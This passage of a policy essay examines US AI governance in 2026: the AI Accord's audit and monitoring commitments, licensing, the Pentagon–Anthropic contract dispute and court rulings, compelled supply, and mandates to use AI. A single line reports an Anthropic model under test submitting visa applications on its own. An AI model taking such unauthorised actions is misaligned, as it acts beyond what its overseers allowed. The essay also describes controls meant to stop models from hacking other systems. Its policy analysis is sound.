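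The Accord's signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that this works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently, and a committee of independent board members will oversee all of this. The company chooses its own auditor. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to get the auditor's approval before releasing a model.

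Two weeks later the administration sounded firmer. Its new task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

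The dates make failure easier to see, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But the more important promises are vague. By December, companies need only announce a "roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls that would keep models out of other people's systems, according to the statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency. The companies are also to monitor "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company could meet every deadline and still have weak controls in February, which would be nominal compliance with a promise rather than a mandate.

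The Accord may have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against companies that mislead the public, and that might include a company that announces safety audits but never carries them out. The commission's chairman is one of the task force's four leaders.

| Instrument | Can it refuse a release? | What can it require? | How can officials enforce it? |
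|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Yes | Proof of safety and effect, and conditions on sale | Withdraw approval or go to court |
| Review under Order 14409 | No | Nothing | No penalty for declining |
| Commerce letter on Fable 5 | Yes, for foreign access | An export licence | Civil and criminal penalties |
| White House Accord | No | Nothing by law; companies promise controls and audits | Public pressure, perhaps consumer law |

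Congress could make some of these promises legally binding. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, includes many of the Accord's principles, such as outside evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may proceed without her Republican co-author.

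### When licensing is worth the trouble

Licensing makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. A hosted scan reader that proves faulty can be withdrawn the same day, so a ministry can approve it on moderate evidence and watch the results. Open weights can't be recalled once released, so it is much less useful to find out afterwards that a model is good at attacking hospitals' computers. The developer also usually knows more about its model than officials do, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

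A licensing law also avoids a possible antitrust problem with voluntary agreements, because companies can each obey it without having to agree with each other. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors are not supposed to coordinate how they do business. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

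One objection is that licensing protects large companies from small ones. If an application costs $5 million, a developer with revenue of $5 billion spends 0.1% of it on the application, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends 25%. Large companies may also help to write the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed its framework to a selected group of companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A licensor can reduce the cost problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and by exempting weaker models, so that most start-ups never have to apply. But it should not exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and that company will still find the process harder than Google does.

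Secrecy makes this worse, because the threshold for a covered model is classified and a developer cannot work out by itself whether its model is covered. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials have a reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them without making it safer. But the government could keep the tests secret and still say who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can challenge the result. The Congressional Research Service adds that sensitive details about many models, held in one place, would be an attractive target for hackers, which is a reason to guard the models well but not to hide the rules.

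Delay has been the most influential objection in Washington. An earlier draft of Order 14409 gave the government 90 days with each model. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump put off signing it after industry complaints, and that the final version allows 30 days. According to Fortune (2026), he said at the time that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of America's lead.

Delay matters more for AI than for drugs. A six-month review takes up 2.5% of the life of a drug that doctors prescribe for 20 years, but half the life of a model that its developer replaces after one year. Officials can shorten the wait by testing while the developer is still preparing the release, if they have enough staff. A legal deadline also helps, but the law has to specify what happens when officials miss it. For a hosted model, the 1938 drug rule may be good enough. Under that rule, the developer can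 go ahead if officials have not objected by the deadline, and officials can still order it to switch the model off. For open weights, a missed deadline should probably count as a refusal, even if that delays some useful models.

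## Can a government make a developer supply its system?

The American government can probably order a developer to sell it an AI system that the developer already sells. It is unclear whether the government can also order the developer to change the system or drop conditions on its use. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with an order of this kind. Anthropic refused to give way, and the government responded by banning its products instead of forcing it to supply them.

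### The Defense Production Act

The threat relied on the Defense Production Act, which President Harry Truman signed in 1950, when the Korean War had raised fears about supplies. The news agency AP explains that the Act lets the president require companies to put government orders needed for national defence ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the president offer loans and other incentives to increase production, and set up voluntary agreements with industry. Congress must renew the Act periodically, and at the time of the threat it was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

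A priority order changes who gets a product first. Suppose a factory makes 100 ventilators a month and has promised all of them to private hospitals. If the government places a priority order for 40, the factory delivers those first, and the private hospitals share the other 60. The order doesn't add any ventilators, which is one reason the Act also provides for loans. A developer short of computing power would likewise have to turn away some customers to serve the government.

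Presidents have used the Act outside wartime. Trump and Joe Biden used it to increase medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden used it again in 2022 to speed up the production of baby formula. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government used it to get priority for contracts for food, bottled water and repairs to the electrical grid. In 2023, Biden relied on it for an order that required AI developers to share safety test results, but not to supply a model. Trump later repealed that order.

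In one of these cases, the government forced sellers to supply a customer they wanted to avoid. Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used the Act to keep gas and electricity flowing to California's utilities during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, even though suppliers feared that the utilities, which were close to bankruptcy, would never pay. This counts against the claim that governments can only restrain, although the gas already existed and California's households wanted it.

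### Existing products, changed products and terms of use

Suppose the company that makes the scan-reading software refuses to sell it to military hospitals. An order to sell them the current version would be much like the order to the gas suppliers, because the company knows how to deliver the product and an official can easily check that it has arrived.

An order to retrain the software to read children's scans as well would require the company to make something new. Its engineers would have to gather the scans, train the model and test it. If the result were poor, an official could hardly tell whether the engineers had been unable or unwilling to do better, so the company would be likely to comply in name only.

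The government might also order the company to drop a contract term that forbids using the software in emergency rooms. The company wouldn't have to change the software, but the order would override its judgement about where its product is safe, and may expose the company to lawsuits if that judgement was right.

The Act's regulations let a company turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the government might try to overrule a refusal, and expected a court case if neither side backed down.

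A commentary on the legal site Mondaq argues that removing a model's safety training produces a fundamentally different system, whose behaviour is hard to predict. That may overstate the difficulty, since Anthropic had already built a less restricted version of its Claude model for national-security customers. But Anthropic chose to build that version and decided which restrictions to keep.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

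The Pentagon was a satisfied customer at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

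Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses that it prohibited for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without adequate human control.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include such a clause.

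Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the two restrictions.

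These threats were hard to reconcile, because the label implies that a company's product is dangerous, while the Act implies that it is necessary. By 26 February the Pentagon seemed to be dropping its threat to use the Act, since its spokesman mentioned only the label and the end of the partnership. Amodei said the same day that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to apply the label. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

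The ban did require Anthropic to keep supplying its system for a time. Hegseth said the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon moved to other suppliers, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with such a move, so this didn't test whether the government could make an unwilling developer keep working.

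### The Pentagon's case

The best argument for the Pentagon is that an elected government should decide how a country fights, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws that limit the military, and courts can enforce those laws. If every supplier could add its own limits to those in the law, soldiers might have to check dozens of contracts before an operation, and a company could change military policy by changing its terms of sale.

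The Pentagon also had practical reasons to worry. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack wouldn't have time to make that call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

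A supplier's preferences might also affect what the model does. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued AI models are so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. If a company trains a model to avoid tasks the company dislikes, the buyer may find out only when the model refuses one. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

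### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, but its argument was about what Claude can do reliably. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models and how they fail. A use can be lawful and still beyond a model's abilities, and a mistake in choosing a target may kill the wrong people.

The company argued that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. An agency may be able to lawfully collect many scattered facts about a person, but until recently it lacked the staff to combine them for millions of people. AI can remove that limit without any change in the law, and a promise to use Claude only lawfully would then permit surveillance that Congress never considered.

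Anthropic also answered the complaint that it wanted a veto over military operations by arguing that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government can choose not to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs.

The two sides were partly arguing about different powers. The Pentagon had a good case for refusing to buy software with conditions it disliked, but it needed a further argument to justify forcing Anthropic to remove the conditions or punishing it for keeping them. Anthropic had a good case for declining to sell, but it is less obvious that a supplier should keep some control over a system once the military depends on it.

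### Judge Lin's ruling

On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She read this as covering secret attacks, such as hidden malicious code, and found that a company openly insisting on contract terms had done nothing of that kind.

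The evidence also undermined the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in battle. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. During the case, the government shifted from arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation to arguing that it might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tested each new version and decided when to install it.

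Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Pentagon's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close". Lin also cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

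The government had also denied Anthropic a hearing before acting, and it conceded that no statute supported the order cutting the company off from all military contractors. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

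This case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a 2018 law with a wider definition of risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the definition covers sabotage, unwanted functions and other manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority held that a supplier need not be hostile. It was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company did nothing to the model after delivery.

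Much depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Anthropic says this reading turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The objection has some force, because nearly every software company arranges how its product works. But the majority was concerned more narrowly that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

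| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Designation lawful |

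The difference between the statutes explains why one designation could fall while the other stood, but not why the judges disagreed about the government's motive, since both cases arose from the same events. The D.C. Circuit may have the better explanation for the label itself, because on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened to apply it if Anthropic refused the clause. But newspapers had been reporting the dispute for weeks by then, and the clause can't easily explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for civilian work.

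Under the rulings, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

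### Why the government didn't need to compel Anthropic

The government threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, then penalised the company's refusal by banning Claude. By contrast, it needed only a single letter to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

Compulsion may still be lawful, and it might have worked. The government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so neither court ruled on one. Officials may have decided against an order because their lawyers doubted it, because a ban was quicker, or because they had other suppliers. They may also have wanted to make an example of Anthropic, as Lin found, and a ban would do that more visibly.

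The other suppliers were probably important. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many to choose from, and by then Anthropic was the only leading developer not supplying the new military network. Suppose five developers could do the job and each has a 70% chance of accepting the government's terms, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.3^5 = 0.998.

An order that was certain to work would raise the government's chance of getting a system by only 0.2 percentage points if several developers could do the job, but from 70% to 100% if only one could.

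OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had rejected from Anthropic. Mondaq suggests that the form of the protections mattered, because OpenAI built them into the technology and arranged for its staff to work alongside the government's, while Anthropic wanted prohibitions in the contract. Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". The Pentagon got an AI system either way, but its use of that system was meaningfully restricted only if Altman was right.

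Competition is a poor substitute for an order if developers refuse together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They wrote in a personal capacity, about two weeks after OpenAI had announced its agreement, too late to prevent it. But if enough engineers at every company objected to the same use, the 70% chances in the example would all fall, and the government would have more reason to compel a developer.

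A government would also have more reason to compel supply when one developer is far ahead. In April, while the Pentagon was still defending its ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. The company gave government partners access and offered national-security customers free help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model. The government got a system that no rival could match, and it did not have to order anyone to supply it because Anthropic wanted the government to use it.

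### Free speech and orders to supply

A developer might argue that a supply order violates the First Amendment. American courts generally don't let the government force people to express a message. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make pupils salute the flag, and in 2023 it held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs.

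But in 2006 the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. It reasoned that the law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. An order to deliver an existing scan reader looks much more like this case than the designer's, because the company would be handing over a tool, and few people would take the tool's tumour markings as a statement of the company's beliefs.

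An order to retrain a chatbot is harder to classify. Developers choose what such a model will say about violence, politics or religion, and Mondaq notes that these choices are arguably expressive. The argument is weaker for a model that steers drones than for one that writes essays. Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic said in public about its limits, but it doesn't settle whether the government could make Anthropic remove them.

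### Patents and seizure

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the US government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but can't get an order stopping the use. The government can extend this protection to its contractors, so it can have another company make the invention.

A government may only need to threaten to act. In 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians, the American health secretary threatened to bypass Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved its price to the government. The threat was believable because other manufacturers already knew how to make the drug.

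This power would be less useful against an AI developer. A patent has to describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, but a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are usually a trade secret. A ministry with permission to use a patented training method would still have to train its own model or find another company that could.

The government might try to seize the weights and pay for them, as it does when it takes land for a road. The president can't do this just because he considers it necessary. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman couldn't seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Even a lawful seizure would leave officials with a copy that its makers no longer improved. AI engineers can resign and join a competitor, whereas the steelworkers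 would probably have kept working in a seized mill.

### A duty to serve everyone

Railways and telephone companies have long been common carriers, so they must serve anyone who asks, on reasonable and equal terms. Congress could impose a similar duty on AI developers. A company that sold private hospitals an AI system for reading medical scans could then no longer refuse to supply a military hospital because the company disliked the army.

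Such a duty fits standard products best. A railway carries every customer's grain in much the same way, but a hospital may need the software adapted to its old scanners. Common carriers also don't normally have to offer a service they have never provided, so the duty would do little to make a developer build something new. It also might not remove a safety term that applied equally to every customer, so Anthropic could perhaps have kept its two restrictions by including them in every contract.

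A broad duty to supply would also make it harder for developers to refuse service for safety reasons. Developers now close accounts when they suspect misuse, sometimes before they can prove it. If every rejected customer could sue for access, a developer might keep serving people it suspected of planning a cyberattack. The law would need exceptions for safety, and courts would then have to decide which refusals were really about safety.

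### Supply for harmful uses

A power to compel supply covers harmful uses as well as beneficial ones. The test under the Defense Production Act is whether national defence requires a product, regardless of whether the product will do good. The Pentagon denied that it wanted Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. But the order it threatened would have removed the contract's prohibitions on both, and a later administration might have wanted Claude for those uses.

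A health ministry that can order a company to supply emergency rooms with a system that reads medical scans may also be able to order it to supply an insurer that wants to find early signs of illness and refuse to cover those patients. If the company had forbidden this use, it would have to permit it. The order would then increase use by removing a restriction that protected patients.

A legislature could write a narrower law that allows orders only for listed purposes, such as reading medical scans during an epidemic. The law could also require the government to pay the developer, and let the developer appeal to independent experts if it believes its product is unsafe for that purpose. This would make it harder for officials to compel harmful uses, but it would also exclude beneficial uses that nobody thought to list.

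## Can people and organisations be made to use AI, and does it help?

Governments and employers can make people log in to an AI system, and some have made people use it heavily. There is much less evidence that such orders help. In the best-documented case, a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. They doubled it within a year, but nobody knows how much of the increase came from the order.

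### Access, recorded use and results

A health ministry that wants hospitals to use scan-reading software could order any of three things. It could require access, which means installing the software and training staff. It could require recorded use, such as running 90% of chest scans through the software. Or it could require results, such as fewer missed tumours.

An inspector can check in an afternoon whether staff have access to an AI tool, and the software records how often they use it. Results are much harder to measure. Suppose a hospital misses 40 tumours one year and 34 the next. If the misses are independent, chance alone typically moves the yearly number by about √40, or roughly six, so the improvement may be luck. Some missed tumours are also found only years later.

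A hospital might also achieve the results without AI, perhaps by hiring a second radiologist. Patients would be just as well off, but the ministry would not have increased AI use. A ministry that wants something it can check every month will therefore probably order recorded use of AI.

### Why people do what is counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In a simple version with two tasks, the employer pays a for each unit of effort on one task and b for each unit on the other. The employee's payoff, before counting risk, is

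a × t₁ + b × t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where t₁ and t₂ are the amounts of effort and C is what the total effort costs her. If a is larger than b, every hour she moves to the better-paid task increases her pay and costs her nothing, so she neglects the other task completely. She will do both only if the employer pays the same for each.

But the employer sees effort only through imperfect measures. If pay depends on a poor measure, it depends partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate an employee who dislikes risk. The worse the measure of a task, the less pay should depend on it. If the employer can hardly measure a task, b should be close to zero. If that task is also essential, a should be close to zero too, because any reward for the measurable task would draw effort away from the essential one. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other task perfectly.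 This works only if employees do some work without extra pay, as the model assumes.

Suppose a doctor has an hour a day to use scan-reading software. Running a scan and filing the result takes one minute, and studying the marked areas and arranging any follow-up takes four more. Left to herself, she handles 12 scans properly. If the hospital ranks doctors by the number of scans they log, she can log 60 by skipping the study and follow-up. Recorded use would be five times as high, but patients would get no benefit.

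Most doctors care about their patients, which makes this less likely. Let p be the reward for each logged scan, and v the value she herself places on handling a scan properly. In five minutes she can handle one scan properly, which is worth p + v to her, or log five scans, which is worth 5p. She does the work properly if

p + v > 5p, or v > 4p.

If v is €8, a reward of €1 does no harm, but a reward of €3 makes it worthwhile for the doctor to log scans without reading them. A threat to dismiss doctors who log too few has the same effect as a large reward. Nominal compliance can therefore increase as the ministry strengthens its rewards or threats. The ministry could reduce it by checking a random sample of scans to see whether the doctor acted on them, though this takes skilled people's time.

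### Usage leaderboards

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. It also began tracking how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) they used. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that some employees inflated their totals. Fortune (2026) adds that they ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Officially, the totals didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them.

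*The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce wasting tokens in the same way. According to Fortune, a Meta employee had built a leaderboard for fun and took it down two days after the press reported on it. Meta had told its staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, which sounds like a target for results, but impact is harder to count than tokens.

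These reports rest on a few employees' accounts, so they don't show how much of the use was wasted. But tokens are an especially poor target because they measure what the company spends. For example, an engineer who solves a problem with one good question ranks below a colleague who needs fifty.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's education ministry announced in January 2023 that it would introduce digital textbooks with built-in AI in 2025. That October it told publishers that every school would have to adopt them. Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program* reports that state auditors later criticised the ministry for skipping a pilot and not asking students, parents or teachers whether adoption should be compulsory. The publishers also started work before receiving key technical standards, and then had to redesign their systems.

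Opposition grew in the National Assembly, and in January 2025 the ministry let each school decide whether to use the textbooks that year. The textbooks arrived in March, and Scroll.in gives an adoption rate of 37% for the first semester. Politics seems to have influenced the schools' choices. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, the adoption rate for at least one subject was 98% in conservative Daegu, while 8% of schools in more liberal Sejong used the textbooks.

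Few students used the textbooks even in schools that had chosen them. The auditors found that from March to the end of May, an average of 60% of students never logged in and only 8.1% used the textbooks on more than ten days. If 37% of the country's students had access, the share who used them on more than ten days was about

0.37 × 0.081 = 0.03, or 3%.

The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at pilot schools, and 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that the product was just a digital version of the paper book and offered little benefit.

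The Star's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025) reports that on 4 August 2025 the National Assembly removed AI textbooks' official status by limiting the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. Schools could still use them as teaching material, but without state funding. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported that applications were expected to fall to 2 to 3% in the second semester.

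The mandate ended before lessons began, so this is not proof that use mandates fail. A compulsory programme would have given nearly every student access and might have produced many more logins, but it would not have dealt with the teachers' main complaint, which was about the product. The auditors measured use but not learning, so their figures don't show whether the few regular users learned more. The ministry had not piloted the product, though it had expected subscriptions to cost 336 billion won in 2025 and more than a trillion in 2028.

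### Orders to officials in China and the United States

China has set AI adoption targets for its whole economy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is addressed to provincial governments and ministries, so it puts pressure on officials but does not directly order businesses or households to use AI. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) describes it as a guideline.

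The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that nobody has explained how officials will measure penetration. Suppose that of 100 households, 75 own a phone with an AI assistant, 30 use the assistant every week and five rely on it for something important. Penetration could be 75%, 30% or 5%, and an official under pressure to report 70% has an incentive to count ownership. China does not appear to have published a figure for either target since.

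The Executive Office of the President's binding memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) gave every American federal agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and the largest agencies 180 days to publish an AI strategy. Agencies must also share their AI code with one another, with some exceptions. These duties concern access and preparation more than use, so an agency could fulfil most of them before its staff used AI for anything. The memorandum also requires an agency to stop using AI for an important decision if it can't control the risks.

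Reported use has grown since then. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). By these figures, the total had already roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, before the memorandum existed. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from GAO, Congress's audit office, found a smaller increase between those years, from 571 to 1,110 uses at 11 agencies, but even that was faster than the growth in 2025. Clearer reporting rules explain some of the growth in both years. The totals are therefore no evidence that the memorandum sped up adoption, though growth might have slowed further without it.

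Of the listed uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not started. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risks. The government was also making it harder for agencies to employ people who could adopt AI well, even as it ordered them to adopt it. Brookings also found that agencies had posted only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, and that staff cuts may have removed experts hired a year earlier.

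### The company that asked its engineers to double their output

Private companies can enforce a use mandate more directly than most governments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. The paper itself studies an unnamed mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and colleagues normally review it before merging it into the product.

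He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement, an increase to 2.09 times the earlier figure.

Early adopters of AI had been more productive than their colleagues before they adopted it, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have made AI look too good. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output after starting to use AI with the same person's earlier output. They then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If an adopter's output rises by 30% and the colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is

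1.30 ÷ 1.10 = 1.18, or 18%.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had increased output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. The heaviest users improved most, but this may partly be because productive developers have more work to give to AI.

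Some evidence suggests the developers were not just gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pull requests would have reduced it. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The study cannot show whether the order caused the increase, because everyone at the company received it at the same time and there was no comparison group. Output changed little when the order came. Most developers started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, over the following months, so the order may have worked by getting them to start. They might also have started anyway, since AI coding tools were improving and spreading quickly at other companies too.

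### What the target left out

The target counted merged pull requests but not how carefully anyone had read them. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 earlier pull requests there were now 310, so the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to

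310 × 0.32 = 99.

AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%. But the total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number with human comments still rose, from 39 to about 65 for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period.

The multitask model predicts this when an employer rewards writing code but not reviewing it. But a shortage of reviewers' time would have the same effect, even if nobody cared about the target.

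It is not clear that the product suffered. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share that reversed earlier changes also fell slightly. These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but not code that works today and will be hard to maintain in two years. The researchers had no data on customers or service failures.

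The gains were also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. At 44.3 pull requests a month, $856 is about $19 each, which is cheap if the changes are useful. This company had unlimited AI budgets and plenty of new code, and the gain in its older code was small and statistically uncertain, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

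### From code to finished products

A company may produce twice as much code without delivering twice as much to its customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who started using AI with similar ones and compared how their work changed. Coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, and by a cumulative 180% once developers had autonomous agents.

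The increases were smaller at stages closer to the finished product. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in coding activity came with 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

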